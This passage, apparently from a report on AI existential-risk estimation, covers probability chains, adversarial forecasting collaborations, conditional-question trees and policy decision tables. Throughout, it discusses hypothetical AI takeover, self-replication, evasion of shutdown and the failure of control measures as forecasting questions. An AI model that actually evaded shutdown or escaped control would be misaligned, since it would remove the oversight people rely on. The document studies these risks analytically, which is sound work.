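Suppose a catastrophe requires six steps, each with a 60% chance, so the risk is 4.7%. Now suppose each step's chance is equally likely to be 30% or 90%, independently of the others. The average for each step is still 60%, and there are 64 equally likely combinations of these chances.

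| Steps at 90% | Combinations | Risk |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 0.07% |
| 1 | 6 | 0.2% |
| 2 | 15 | 0.7% |
| 3 | 20 | 2.0% |
| 4 | 15 | 5.9% |
| 5 | 6 | 17.7% |
| 6 | 1 | 53.1% |

The median risk is 2.0%, less than half the original figure. Replacing 60% with 30% halves the product, while replacing it with 90% multiplies the product by only 1.5, so one low value and one high value together reduce the product by a quarter. But the mean is still 4.7%, because the few combinations with very high risks offset the many with low ones. When inputs are independent, the mean of their product always equals the product of their means.

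An analyst who wants the overall probability of catastrophe needs the mean. If half the boxes in a batch each have a 1% chance of exploding and the other half each have a 19% chance, a person who has to open one at random faces a 10% risk, which is the mean of the two. The median describes the risk that a typical combination of inputs would give.

In *'Dissolving' AI Risk*, Bates applied this kind of calculation to the survey, using a method that Anders Sandberg, Eric Drexler and Toby Ord developed to study why we see no alien civilizations. A computer picks one answer to each question, possibly from different respondents, multiplies them, and repeats this 5,000 times. More than half the results were below 3%, while about one in 20 were 50% or higher. The headline figure was 1.6%, compared with 18.7% when Bates summarized each answer as a single number and ignored the uncertainty.

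That comparison exaggerates the effect of uncertainty. The 1.6% is the geometric mean of the odds of the 5,000 results, and a few very low results pull it down, as they did for Carlsmith's reviewers. The ordinary mean of the results is 9.65%. Multiplying together the ordinary mean answer to each question gives 9.74%, and the small difference probably comes from questions that some respondents skipped. Allowing for uncertainty therefore barely changed the mean. The 18.7% is higher because Bates calculated it from the geometric mean of the odds for each question, which gives more weight to answers close to 0% or 100%.

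Mixing different people's answers matters more, as it did in the 2023 MTAIR model. Multiplying each person's own answers before averaging raises the mean to about 17.3% and the geometric mean of the odds to only 2.3%.

Bates also merged some of the six steps, leaving four, which made little difference to the headline figure of 1.6%. Removing the highest and lowest tenth of the answers to each question raised the figure to about 7%. It therefore depends much more on a few extreme answers than on the number of steps.

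Bates cared less about the 1.6% than about the spread of results, because a world with a 1% risk and a world with a 50% risk call for different precautions. But the spread represents differences between people who each gave one number per question, not possible states of the world, so it isn't in itself a good reason to find out which world we live in. One person may say 50% because survival seems to depend on a coin toss that no research could predict, while another may say it because they think the risk is either 1% or 99% and research could show which. The survey records these answers as identical, although research is worth far more to the second person.

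### Which changes to try, and what to record

An analyst can begin with changes that should not affect the answer, such as merging two steps, splitting one, adding a cause that affects only one step, or asking for the chance of survival instead of catastrophe. If the answer changes, some of the numbers are inconsistent, and she should review them with the people who provided them before going further.

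She should next test changes that represent real disagreements, such as a cause shared by several steps, another route to the outcome, or a race between two dates. At first, she should make these one at a time to see which one moves the answer. The examples below show how a few of them affect Carlsmith's estimate, using invented values for the new inputs.

| Change to Carlsmith's chain | New input | Risk |
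|---|---|---|
| None | None | 5.1% |
| Merge premises 4 and 5 | 26% for the two together | 5.1% |
| Allow a takeover without a trillion dollars of damage | 10% chance, if premises 1 to 3 are true and premise 4 is false | 5.8% |
| Let researchers solve alignment before the catastrophe | This happens in a third of the cases that would have ended in catastrophe | 3.4% |
| Give premises 3, 4 and 5 a shared cause | Even odds that society copes badly, which adds 20 points to each premise, or well, which subtracts 20 | 8.0% |

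For each change, she should record which old numbers she kept, which new ones she needed and who supplied them. She should also record the answer at the lowest and highest values anyone would defend for each new number. For example, if the chance of a takeover without visible damage could be anywhere from zero to 30%, the risk in that row runs from 5.1% to 7.2%. Where she has used ranges, she should record both the mean and the median.

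Checking some rows also requires asking Carlsmith how he made his estimates. The 8.0% is right only if he estimated premises 4 and 5 without fully taking the earlier ones into account. If he did, his numbers already include the effect of any shared cause, and the answer should stay at 5.1%. The 3.4% likewise assumes that he hadn't already allowed for a timely solution.

The results in the table range from 3.4% to 8.0%, so the estimate stays at "a few percent" under all these changes, but not at "just over 5%". The changes could therefore affect a decision that depends on whether the risk is above 5%, but not one that depends on whether it is above 1%. Carlsmith's own low and high inputs produced a much wider range, from about 1% to 40%, which suggests that the inputs matter more than small changes of shape like these. Replacing the chain with a model like Soares's is a much larger change,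 and the table can't show how far that would move the answer.

An answer probably comes from the form of the model if splitting a step is enough to change it, if it depends on a 50% that nobody estimated, or if it appears under only one kind of average. An answer that passes these tests may still be wrong, because every version of the model can share the same bad input. For example, the variations on the eleven-variable network all use its 65% for affordable hardware unless someone questions that figure.

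The analyst may also have no basis for judging how likely each structure is to be right. *Beyond P(doom) for AI Risk* (Lohn, 2026) argues that risk analysts don't have to ask experts only for probabilities, and promotes other ways of expressing uncertainty. An analyst who can't weight the structures can then list each result beside the assumption that produced it. Averaging the results would require a probability for each structure, adding another set of numbers that nobody had estimated.

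## Looking for shared questions instead of a shared model

An analyst who can't merge two models can leave both as they are and look for a crux that both sides recognize. This is an event that people will be able to observe fairly soon, to which the two sides assign different probabilities, and which both think bears on the risk. The two sides can use it without accepting each other's variables, because each only has to give the event a probability and say how the outcome would change its estimate of the risk.

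*Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk* (Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues, 2024) describes an ideal case. One person puts the risk of extinction from AI at 1% and another puts it at 40%. Both think extinction is 90% likely if AI causes explosive economic growth by 2030 and less than 1% likely if it doesn't. They differ only because the first gives that growth a 1% chance and the second gives it 44%. By the end of 2030 they would know whether it had happened, and they would then agree almost perfectly.

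Real disagreements about AI are much harder to resolve with shared questions. Rosenberg's team at the Forecasting Research Institute spent April and May 2023 helping 22 people look for questions whose answers would narrow their disagreement, and the best one they found would close about a twentieth of the gap.

### Eight weeks with the other side

The project was an adversarial collaboration, in which opponents work together to find out what would settle their dispute. Eleven participants were skeptics, nine of them superforecasters. The institute had noticed most of the skeptics in a 2022 tournament, where they gave AI a very low chance of causing extinction and explained their reasoning well. The other eleven, called the "concerned" group, were AI safety researchers and generalists who knew the field. Staff at Open Philanthropy, which funded the project, recommended many of this group.

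The participants estimated the risk that AI would cause an existential catastrophe by 2100. Their definition was narrower than Carlsmith's and included only extinction or a collapse lasting at least a million years, with fewer than a million people alive or a world economy below $1 trillion a year. Carlsmith's 5% also covers worlds where billions of people live on without any power, so his figure doesn't belong in a table with theirs.

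The skeptics read Holden Karnofsky's essays on why this could be the most important century, and most attended sessions with AI risk experts. Every two weeks, each participant had a call with someone from the other group. The two had to summarize each other's views and then think of questions they might answer differently.

| | Skeptics | Concerned |
|---|---|---|
| Median hours spent | 80 | 31 |
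| Median risk at the start | 0.10% | 25% |
| Median risk at the end | 0.12% | 20% |
| Range at the end | 0.0001% to 2% | 2.4% to 55% |
| Raised their estimate | 5, plus 1 who corrected a typo | 0 |
| Lowered their estimate | 4 | 6 |

The gap shrank by about five percentage points, but argument seems to have contributed little. Three of the six concerned participants who changed their estimates said that governments and the public had begun to take AI risk seriously after OpenAI released GPT-4 that March. Another had learned more about how often other species died out after humans arrived, and another had shifted some probability from catastrophe to AI takeover. The sixth gave no reason.

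Critics of the 2022 tournament had suggested that superforecasters hadn't absorbed the case for worry. That now looks unlikely to be the main problem. In a closing survey, participants listed the best arguments on both sides, and each group's account of the other's case was close to what the other group wrote. For instance, both said the skeptics' case rests on how many things would have to go wrong and how hard it is to kill everyone. However, people can repeat an argument without feeling its force, and the concerned group put in far fewer hours.

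The small change in beliefs in *Belief updating in AI-risk debates* (Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues, *Risk Analysis*, December 2025) may be fairly normal. In *Reflections on adversarial collaboration from the adversaries*, a survey of scholars who had taken part in adversarial collaborations, about 34% reported a change of belief, 24% reported none, and 41% said it was complicated. Many of those scholars could at least run experiments together, but nobody can run experiments on the year 2100.

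### How much an answer is worth

The participants and the institute's staff came up with about 250 ideas for questions. To rank the most promising ones, they needed to know how much each answer would matter. Whether aliens will land would be a poor choice of question because almost nobody expects them to, even though a landing would change a lot of minds.

Rosenberg and colleagues used a measure called *value of information*, which is how much a person expects the answer to one question to improve her forecast on another. They scored each forecast by taking the logarithm of the probability the forecaster gave to the outcome that occurred. A probability of 100% scores zero, and any lower probability scores below zero.

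Their example is Alice, who puts the risk of catastrophe at 20%. She gives a 35% chance that by 2030 AI will copy itself and avoid shutdown, and if that happens her estimate of the risk will rise to 28%. Her estimate if it doesn't happen follows from those three numbers, because the two cases have to average out to 20%:

(0.20 − 0.35 × 0.28) / 0.65 = 15.7%

Before Alice learns anything, she has a 20% chance of scoring log(0.20) and an 80% chance of scoring log(0.80). Her expected score, using base-10 logarithms, is −0.2173. The same calculation works for the other rows.

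| What Alice knows | Her estimate of the risk | Her expected score |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing yet | 20% | −0.2173 |
| AI can copy itself and avoid shutdown (35% likely) | 28% | −0.2575 |
| It can't (65% likely) | 15.7% | −0.1888 |
| Average of the two answers | 20% | −0.2128 |

Learning the answer improves Alice's expected score by 0.0045, which is the question's value of information. An oracle that told her whether the catastrophe would happen would raise her score to zero, an improvement of 0.2173. The question is therefore worth about 2% of an oracle, which puts it among the better ones for the concerned group. A "yes" would make Alice less certain than she is now, since 28% is closer to an even chance, but a "no" is more likely and would make her more certain.

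For a skeptic at 0.1%, even the oracle is worth only 0.0034, less than Alice gets from her one question, because the skeptic already feels nearly sure of the answer. The skeptic also can't consistently expect her estimate to change much. If she gave herself more than a 10% chance of someday reaching 1%, her estimate today would have to be above 0.1%. It is therefore fairer to compare the two groups by the percentage of the oracle's value that a question provides.

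### The best questions

Participants spent about ten minutes each on 33 questions and about an hour each on four. The table lists some questions that would resolve by 2030. The figures are medians, and the last two columns show each question's value as a percentage of an oracle's.

| Event by 2030 | Chance: concerned | Chance: skeptics | Value: concerned | Value: skeptics |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Three of five named alignment researchers halve their estimates of AI risk | 20% | 3% | 2.43% | 0% |
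| Two major powers are at war for a year | 11.5% | 2% | 2.04% | 0% |
| Testers find that AI can replicate, acquire resources and evade shutdown | 25% | 1% | 1.35% | 0.90% |
| The median superforecaster from the 2022 tournament gives AI extinction at least 5% | 30% | 5% | 0.43% | 1.15% |
| Top superforecasters are over 90% sure that technology able to cause human extinction will exist by 2100 | 40% | 20% | 0% | 0.45% |
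| The US economy has grown by at least 4% a year on average | 25% | 10% | 0% | 0% |

Each group would learn most from seeing people it already trusted change their minds. Participants probably assumed that something convincing must have happened to change those people's minds, rather than planning simply to defer to them. The median skeptic wouldn't assume the same if alignment researchers changed their minds.

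Many participants saw no clear link between 4% economic growth and catastrophe, so growth was useless as a shared question, even though it often comes up in arguments about AI. The median person in each group would also learn nothing about the risk of catastrophe from knowing whether the US government requires companies to test AI before deployment.

The row about testers comes from a question about METR (then called ARC Evals), an organization that checks models for dangerous abilities. Of all the questions, this is the one whose answer would most reduce the disagreement between the groups. Rosenberg and colleagues compared every skeptic with every concerned participant, and this question ranked first for 49 of the 121 pairs, counting two nearly identical versions of it.

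The median pair, Blake and Yael (both aliases), put the risk at 0.2% and 22.9%, a gap of 22.7 points. If testers find these abilities by the end of 2030, Yael will rise to 30.5% and Blake will hardly move, so the gap will widen to about 30 points. If testers don't find them, Yael will drop to 19.4% and the gap will narrow to about 19 points. With a compromise probability of 22% that testers find them, the expected gap is about 21.7 points, one point less than at the start. On the logarithmic scale the team used to measure disagreement, the reduction is 5.35%.

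Even that small reduction depends on whose probabilities the analyst uses. Yael gives the finding a 31.5% chance, and 0.315 × 30.5% + 0.685 × 19.4% is 22.9%, which is Yael's current estimate. The two must match, because someone who expects to be less worried later should already be less worried now. So by Yael's probabilities, the gap won't shrink on average. It does shrink on average by the probabilities of someone who thinks the finding is less likely, such as Blake, who gives it a 15% chance. A shared question therefore needs two sides who disagree about how likely the event is, as well as care about it.

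The same arithmetic can also widen a disagreement. Riley, who is concerned, would go from 30% to 15% if the alignment researchers halved their estimates, and to 33.8% if they didn't. Claire, a skeptic, would stay at one in a billion either way. Riley gives the halving a 20% chance, while Claire gives it only 1%. If the researchers don't halve their estimates, as Claire expects, Riley will become more worried and the two will be further apart.

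People within a group can also disagree about what an answer would mean. Kim, a skeptic, would go from 0.02% to 5% if testers found that AI could replicate and evade shutdown. Ume, who is concerned, would go from 60% to 3% on the same finding, ending below Kim. Ume thought a misaligned system with these abilities would be unlikely to reveal them in a test, so a system that did would probably be aligned.

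All these values depend on people predicting their own reactions, which is hard. One question was about two incidents in which AI kills large numbers of people, the second deadlier than the first. After ten minutes' thought, the median concerned participant expected to put the risk at 37% if this happened. When the group spent about an hour on a slightly different version, the median was 17%, which meant that the event would now lower their estimate of the risk instead of raising it. Concerned participants also often said that new policies wouldn't change their estimates much, but three of them lowered their estimates during the project because of the political response to AI.

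### What the groups expect after 2030

Much of the disagreement is about events too far off for questions that resolve by 2030 to cover. Both groups expect AI to outdo people at more than 95% of economically relevant cognitive work by 2100, with a median probability of 90% among the skeptics and 88% in the concerned group. But the concerned group's median estimate of the year by which AI would displace humans as the main force shaping the future was 2045, while the skeptics' was 2450.

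The skeptics gave several reasons for those extra four centuries. A few important tasks may need people long after AI can do the rest, robots may lag far behind software, and companies may not deploy what they can build. Narayanan and Kapoor would find most of these reasons familiar.

Participants also estimated when AI might first cause a broader kind of disaster: extinction, the loss of half the population, or a drop in well-being below 4 on a scale of 10.

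| When the disaster happens | Concerned | Skeptics |
|---|---|---|
| Before 2100 | 35% | 7.6% |
| 2100 to 2200 | 3% | 12% |
| 2200 to 3023 | 1% | 20% |
| Not in the next thousand years | 60% | 70% |

These are medians, so the columns don't add up to exactly 100%. Over a thousand years the groups are only ten points apart, so it would be wrong to say the skeptics think AI is safe. One skeptic called a 1% risk high. But timing and definitions don't explain all of the disagreement. The concerned group gave a 32% chance that AI would kill more than 60% of humanity within some five-year period before 2100, and the skeptics gave it 1%.

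Asking whether economic growth will exceed 15% in a single year by 2070 would tend to push the concerned and skeptical groups further apart, even though their different forecasts make it look like an ideal shared question. The concerned group's median forecast was 43% and the skeptics' was 2%, and their ranges didn't overlap. But participants disagreed about what such growth would imply. Ten thought it would be a sign of higher risk, eight thought lower, and four thought it irrelevant. Some said it would show how powerful AI had become, and others said it would show that people had learned to control it.

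Many of these differences reflected a dispute over the burden of proof. Both groups accepted that extraordinary claims require extraordinary evidence. The skeptics thought it extraordinary to claim that a species that has lasted hundreds of thousands of years will die out within a lifetime. The concerned group thought it extraordinary to claim that people will go on safely beside something smarter than they are, given that many large mammals died out on most continents after humans arrived. One participant noticed that skeptics multiply the probabilities of the things that must go wrong for a catastrophe to happen, while concerned people multiply the probabilities of the things that must go right to prevent one. Carlsmith and Soares differ in the same way.

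The skeptics also gave little weight to theoretical arguments with many steps and wanted to see AI do something dangerous first. The resolution of a forecasting question can provide such a demonstration, but it can't determine what people should believe before then.

### Growing questions on a tree

The institute also developed a way to get questions from one expert at a time. For *Conditional Trees*, McCaslin, Rosenberg and colleagues (2024) interviewed 21 experts on AI and existential risk and three superforecasters. The interviewer first asked for the probability that AI would cause human extinction by 2100, defined as fewer than 5,000 people left. The expert then named an event, at least 10% likely, that would change that probability a lot. Later events could be conditional on earlier ones, so the answers formed a small branching Bayesian network, with a different estimate of the probability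 of extinction at the end of each branch.

The team turned the interview answers into 75 questions precise enough to resolve. Eight superforecasters gave the probabilities needed to compare 13 of these with ten of the most popular AI questions on two forecasting sites. Nine of the 13 were more valuable than any of the popular questions. Among questions resolving by 2030, those from the interviews were on average nine times as valuable as the popular ones.

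One of the best questions was whether AI systems would take over administrative power in some country by 2030, for example by freezing the assets of 1% of the population for over a year or by keeping 5% of voting-age citizens out of a national election. It was 3.55% as valuable as an oracle. The best of the popular questions scored 0.28%. A question about human-machine intelligence parity, the subject of the Metaculus forecast that Narayanan and Kapoor cite, scored 0.14%.

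The raters were few and relatively skeptical, however, and they favored questions about visible harm, while the experts cared more about whether anyone had succeeded in aligning advanced AI. The method also took more than 20 interviews and a lot of careful drafting, so McCaslin and colleagues suggest shorter interviews that each produce one or two questions. An analyst with only two models to compare could probably manage that.

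### How the 2022 forecasts scored

If one side's near-term forecasts turned out much better, an analyst might trust its long-term ones more. The 2022 Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament offers a first test. Its 169 participants tried to persuade one another, with little success. The median superforecaster put the chance of AI causing extinction by 2100 at 0.38%, and the median AI expert put it at 3%.

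By mid-2025, 38 of the tournament's 172 questions had resolved. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong in the largest existential risk forecasting tournament?* gives the probabilities each group had assigned to the results AI went on to achieve.

| Result | Superforecasters | Domain experts |
|---|---|---|
| Score on MATH (competition mathematics) | 9.3% | 21.4% |
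| Score on MMLU (exam questions in many subjects) | 7.2% | 25% |
| Score on QuALITY (questions about long texts) | 20.1% | 43.5% |
| Gold-level result at the International Mathematical Olympiad by July 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% |
| Average | 9.7% | 24.6% |

Both groups badly underestimated AI progress, and the superforecasters did worse. The superforecasters had expected the Olympiad result in 2035 and the experts in 2030. The four results aren't independent, because a person who expected language models to improve slowly would have missed all four for the same reason. Multiplying the ratios between the columns as if the results were independent would give a ratio of about 65 to 1 in the experts' favor. The true ratio is much smaller, perhaps not far above the two-to-one or four-to-one of a single row.

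The experts did worse on other questions, such as carbon capture. They expected machines to capture 0.60 million tons of carbon dioxide from the air in 2024, while superforecasters expected 0.32 million. The real figure was 0.01 million. Over all 38 questions, the two groups were about equally accurate. Individual forecasters were no more accurate than simply assuming nothing would change, partly because many of the questions were about rare events or slow trends. Taking the median of everyone's forecasts improved accuracy considerably.

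The Forecasting Research Institute found no significant correlation between people's accuracy on these questions and their estimates of long-term risk. An analyst could reasonably give the AI experts more weight on how fast AI will improve, but these accuracy scores don't justify giving them more weight on whether it will kill everyone.

### What both camps expected in 2025

Members of the *AI 2027* and *AI as Normal Technology* teams tried the same approach in July 2025, at a two-day workshop held by CSET, a technology policy center at Georgetown University. They looked for near-term predictions on which they strongly disagreed and were surprised to find none. In November 2025, Kapoor, Narayanan, Kokotajlo, Lifland and Thomas Larsen published a joint statement, drafted by the computer scientist Nicholas Carlini, that described what they agreed on.

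Much of it depends on what they call strong AGI, meaning AI that can do virtually everything the best humans can, just as well, but faster and more cheaply. They all thought strong AGI would probably not arrive before 2029. Thirteen months later, some of their expectations have held up better than others.

| What they expected | How it looks in December 2026 |
|---|---|
| AI could match or beat experts on most existing benchmarks by 2027 or 2028 | On course |
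| Until strong AGI arrives, AI will speed up AI research, but not dramatically | Disputed |
| Until then, AI will be mostly a tool and unable to work alone for long periods | Out of date |
| In early 2029, AI will still be unable to discover new science independently | Already wrong in mathematics |
| In early 2029, people will still do most jobs | Holding so far |
| At the end of 2029, AI may still be unreliable at errands such as booking a flight | Open |

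The biggest miss concerns discovery. In May 2026 an internal OpenAI model disproved a famous 1946 conjecture by Paul Erdős, as The Decoder reported in *OpenAI shifts the boundary of automated reasoning*. In October, OpenAI's models proved the local smoothing conjecture, a central problem about waves, as the company announced in *Working with academic communities to build scientific understanding*. AI agents now often finish software tasks that would take a skilled person a day or more.

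Evidence about AI research is mixed. Decrypt's *Google Says AI Isn't Building Itself Yet* (October 2026) reports Google DeepMind's finding that its progress hadn't sped up significantly, even though AI wrote most of its production code. A month later Koray Kavukcuoglu, one of the lab's leaders, said in an interview that AI's help in building its successors was a major factor in recent gains, according to The News International. Productivity growth in the wider economy looks more ordinary. The US Bureau of Labor Statistics reported in November that output per hour had risen 2.1% in a year, at the low end of its recent range.

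The Remote Labor Index falls between these two kinds of evidence. Mazeika and colleagues introduced it in October 2025 to measure how often AI agents complete real, paid freelance projects at least as well as a human professional. The best agent at the time scored 2.5%. In *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (November 2026), Anthropic reported 41.3% for Claude Fable 5.2.

Narayanan and Kapoor have long argued that success on benchmarks is poor evidence that AI can do a job. That argument is harder to make when the benchmark consists of projects somebody paid for. They could reply that the best agent still fails on most of the projects, and that a self-contained freelance job leaves out much of what employees do. Kokotajlo's side could point out that the success rate rose more than sixteenfold in about a year. Neither side had published a probability for this result, so nobody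 can say which side it counts against.

The agreement on policy has held up better, perhaps because it depended less on dates. Both teams want more alignment research, independent audits, protection for whistleblowers, and government staff who can follow what AI companies are doing. They would treat every AI system as possibly misaligned and keep today's systems from controlling things like nuclear weapons or data centers. They also think rapid, secret improvement of AI would be dangerous and that governments should watch for it. They would encourage the use of AI throughout the economy, partly because people would learn about its risks by using it.

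The reasons still differ, because *AI 2027* predicts that the control measures Narayanan and Kapoor rely on will fail as systems become increasingly superhuman.

### When an answer changes nobody's mind

The joint statement contains one question that could distinguish between the two models. Kapoor and Narayanan accept that if anyone develops and deploys strong AGI within the next decade, their framework will have failed or stopped being useful. But the *AI 2027* team's median dates for strong AGI were 2030, 2033 and 2035, so the answer may come only when it is too late to prepare. If strong AGI hasn't arrived by 2029, neither side will have to change much, because both predicted that. Both sides also made the failed prediction about scientific discovery, so it doesn't favor either of them.

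Even when two sides give an event different probabilities, the more likely outcome may barely change an observer's view of which side to trust. Suppose she starts out trusting the concerned and skeptical groups equally. The concerned group gave a 25% chance that testers would make a positive finding by 2030, and the skeptical group gave 1%. If they do, her weight on the concerned group should rise from 50% to 96%. If they don't, it should fall only to 43%, because the concerned group also thought a positive finding was unlikely.

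Other events surprise both groups but have little bearing on the dispute, because neither group's estimate of the risk depends much on them. One of the ten-minute questions in the 2023 collaboration was whether AI would solve novel mathematics problems by 2030. The concerned group gave this a 10% chance and the skeptics 20%. The proofs of 2026 look very much like a "yes". But the median concerned participant had expected to put the risk of catastrophe at 20% after a "yes" and about 24% after a "no", and the median skeptic had expected to put it at 0.12% and 0.10%.

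People may also picture different events when they answer the same question. "Evading shutdown" could mean that an AI pays for spare copies of itself on several cloud services, or that it breaks into a secure data center and hides there. A worried forecaster may imagine the second and a skeptic the first. One skeptic objected that an AI might qualify for the METR question "only barely", without harming anyone or being able to improve itself. If testers announced a borderline case, both forecasters could say they had expected it.

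Scientists have the same trouble with theories that explain different things. *The role of active inference in conscious awareness*, a study from an adversarial collaboration on consciousness, notes that a theory may need extra assumptions to predict the result of an experiment designed around another theory. If the prediction fails, the theory's supporters can drop an extra assumption and keep the theory. Narayanan and Kapoor's model needs such assumptions to predict a score on the Remote Labor Index, because it is mainly about how fast institutions change. The skeptics who expect AI to displace humans around 2450 can keep their forecast even more easily, because almost any result in 2030 is compatible with a date four centuries away.

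An analyst can limit this room by getting written answers before the event. For each question, she needs each side's probability that the event will happen, its estimates of the risk after a "yes" and after a "no", and an example of the weakest case it would count as a "yes". She should also ask each side which assumption it would give up first if its forecast turned out to be wrong. If the answer is always an assumption outside the core of that side's model, the question isn't a crux for that side, however far apart the two probabilities are.

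## Reporting the result and making decisions with it

Most of the shared questions won't resolve before 2030, and lawmakers may have to act sooner, so the analyst has to report something while the two models still disagree. A single pooled figure is easiest to report, but a reader can't judge it without knowing how the analyst produced it.

### What to put beside the figure

If she reports the average of the nine complete reviews of Carlsmith's argument, 13.6%, a lawmaker could easily take it for a typical expert's view. The table below lists what else the report should contain.

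| Item | Entry for this example |
|---|---|
| Outcome and date | Existential catastrophe from power-seeking AI by 2070, leaving out people who use AI to seize power |
| Each reviewer's own result | Nine stated totals, from 0.00002% (Thorstad) to 65% (Kokotajlo) |
| Combined result | Mean 13.6%, median 3.5% |
| Weights | Equal, chosen by the analyst |
| Imputed numbers | None |
| Who is missing | Wallace, Anonymous 2 and Soares, who skipped or merged steps; an economist who kept a review private; everyone Open Philanthropy didn't ask |
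| Age of the answers | Posted between December 2021 and July 2023 |

The report should state who chose the weights, because anyone who chooses them after seeing the totals can influence the result. The person choosing them can avoid suspicion by setting them before seeing the totals, or by showing how the result changes across all the weights that anyone involved would defend.

She can enter "None" for imputed numbers only because she left out the incomplete reviews. If she had included Wallace's review and filled in its missing premise 6 with Carlsmith's 95%, she should have said so and given the result at the lowest and highest values she considered reasonable for that premise. The value chosen hardly affects the result for Wallace, but it can affect it a great deal for a skeptic who rejects an early step, as in the earlier example of a skeptic who left a blank.

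A report should explain why some people declined to use the form, as well as listing them in a table. Soares, who gave the highest total, merged the steps for a reason that bears on whether the steps are any good. A lawmaker would learn more from a sentence on each person's reason than from another decimal place in the average.

### Three policies under two models

A decision-maker also needs to know how the disagreement affects the choice between policies. In an invented example, a government can make no new rules, require independent audits of AI companies, or pause the training of more powerful systems. A catastrophe counts as a loss of 100 units, audits as a loss of 2, and a pause as a loss of 10. The expected loss from a policy is the loss from the policy itself plus 100 times the risk of catastrophe that remains. In the more pessimistic risk model, the risk remaining after audits is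 0.12, so the expected loss with audits is 2 + 0.12 × 100, or 14 units.

| Policy | Risk: worried model | Risk: skeptical model | Loss: worried | Loss: skeptical | Average loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No new rules | 20% | 1% | 20 | 1 | 10.5 |
| Audits | 12% | 0.5% | 14 | 2.5 | 8.25 |
| Pause | 2% | 0.2% | 12 | 10.2 | 11.1 |

The worried camp ranks the pause first, the skeptical camp ranks no new rules first, and both rank audits second. Neither camp gives up much by accepting audits. The worried camp expects to lose 2 units more than under its first choice, and the skeptical camp expects to lose 1.5 more. Audits have the lowest average loss whenever the worried model gets between 20% and 79% of the weight, so the camps can settle on audits without agreeing on an exact weight.

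Suppose the other numbers stay the same, but the worried camp thinks companies will find ways around the audits, so that audits reduce the risk only to 17%.

| Policy | Loss: worried | Loss: skeptical | Average loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| No new rules | 20 | 1 | 10.5 |
| Audits | 19 | 2.5 | 10.75 |
| Pause | 12 | 10.2 | 11.1 |

The average now favors no new rules, which is the skeptics' first choice and the worried camp's last. If the worried model gets 54% of the weight instead of 50%, the average favors the pause, which the two camps rank the opposite way. Audits don't come first at any weight. They would still have the smallest worst-case sacrifice, but the worried camp would give up 7 units, nearly as much as with no new rules, and would hardly see that as a compromise.

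In both versions the average risk without new rules is 10.5%. A lawmaker who saw only that figure couldn't tell whether there was a policy both camps could accept.

The example also assumes that both camps think a catastrophe is equally bad. If the skeptics counted it as 1,000 units, perhaps because they care more about future generations, their expected losses would be 10, 7 and 12, and they would prefer audits even though their probabilities stayed the same.

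### When agreement on an action is enough

In the first version, the two camps can agree to require audits without settling their argument about the risk. Something like this happened when members of the *AI 2027* and *AI as Normal Technology* teams endorsed several of the same policies for different reasons.

It works if the policy is acceptable under every model that people seriously hold, and if people mean the same thing by the policy's terms. "Audits" could mean a yearly questionnaire or inspectors with access to unreleased systems, and the worried camp's 12% might apply only to the second.

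The agreement may also be temporary. One side may support audits as a first step toward a pause, and the other as a way to avoid one. If an audit then finds a dangerous system, they will again disagree about whether to pause, with less time to settle it. It would help to write down beforehand what action each audit result would lead to.

People who agree on an action may still disagree about how much to spend on it. A research program that removes a tenth of the risk is worth 2 units in the worried camp's model and 0.1 units in the skeptical camp's. Both camps might fund it, but their budgets could differ by a factor of twenty.

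Countries have sometimes agreed to ban weapons without first agreeing on how probable the harm was. *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* compares proposed "red lines" for AI with the treaties against chemical weapons, biological weapons and landmines, which treat some risks as intolerable at any level. But the signatories of those treaties could readily identify the weapons they were banning. A ban on "AI that could escape human control" needs a test for such systems, and people who disagree about the risk are likely to disagree about the test.

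### The oil platforms off California

MTAIR's main precedent for using a model to resolve a dispute is Rigs-to-Reefs, after which 20 of 22 organizations reportedly backed one plan for California's offshore oil platforms. How far this precedent applies to AI depends on what the organizations disagreed about.

In *A Multi-Attribute Decision Analysis for Decommissioning Offshore Oil and Gas Platforms*, Henrion, Bernstein and Swamy (2015) describe how their team narrowed a long list of options for 27 platforms to two. The owners could remove the platforms completely, as their leases required, for about $1.09 billion, or cut each one off 85 feet below the surface and leave the rest as an artificial reef, which would save about $500 million.

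The team compared the two options on eight considerations, such as cost, air pollution, effects on marine mammals and strict compliance with the leases. Users of the model gave each consideration a *swing weight*, which measures how much they would value moving from the worst outcome to the best. Someone who cared most about saving the $250 million it could cost to remove the largest platform would give cost a weight of 100. If they valued sparing marine mammals the worst outcome a fifth as much, they would give marine mammals a weight of 20.

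Henrion and colleagues then varied the weights one at a time for the largest platform. Partial removal still scored higher than complete removal unless strict compliance had a very high weight. Across all the platforms, partial removal scored higher when the weight on compliance was zero, and complete removal scored higher when it was 100. In the model, uncertainty about the cost of the work affected the result less than most of the weights did, which suggests that the dispute was mainly about values.

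This is very different from the existential risk disputes that Koçak and colleagues analyzed, which were mostly about causes and forecasts. Swing weights can't help two people who agree that extinction would be terrible but disagree about what would cause it.

The parties in California also disagreed about causes, but the model included little of that disagreement. Hecht (2010) describes a long dispute over whether the platforms add fish to the region or merely attract fish from elsewhere. In 2000 a committee of University of California scientists found no strong evidence of a benefit, and in 2001 the governor vetoed an earlier bill partly for that reason. Henrion's team estimated how many fish the platforms produced but lacked the data to model the effect on the whole region. The team also used "strict compliance" as a stand-in for worries about long-term pollution and damage to ecosystems.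 Those worries are partly predictions, but a user of the model could express them only as a preference.

The remaining opponents also had a causal argument. Local environmental groups thought that sparing companies the cost of full removal would encourage them to drill elsewhere. The eight considerations did not include future drilling as a variable, so no choice of weights could represent this concern properly.

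The reef plan also had an advantage that AI policies often lack. Henrion (2015) points out in *Rigs to reefs a win-win for stakeholders* that partial removal cut the cost and avoided most of the environmental harm. The proposal also gave at least 55% of the savings to a fund for ocean conservation, which made it more attractive to environmentalists. By contrast, the pause in the decision table above reduces the risk only at a large cost.

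It is hard to tell how much the model contributed to the agreement. Henrion and colleagues report a "near consensus" and say their results played a role in the law, but give no count of organizations. The legislature's analysis, *AB 2503* (2010), lists seven supporters and two opponents. The opponents, the Environmental Defense Center and Sierra Club California, may be the two holdouts among the 22. Hecht notes that legislators proposed the bill before the study came out, too early for the study to inform it properly, although the bill's supporters later cited the findings.

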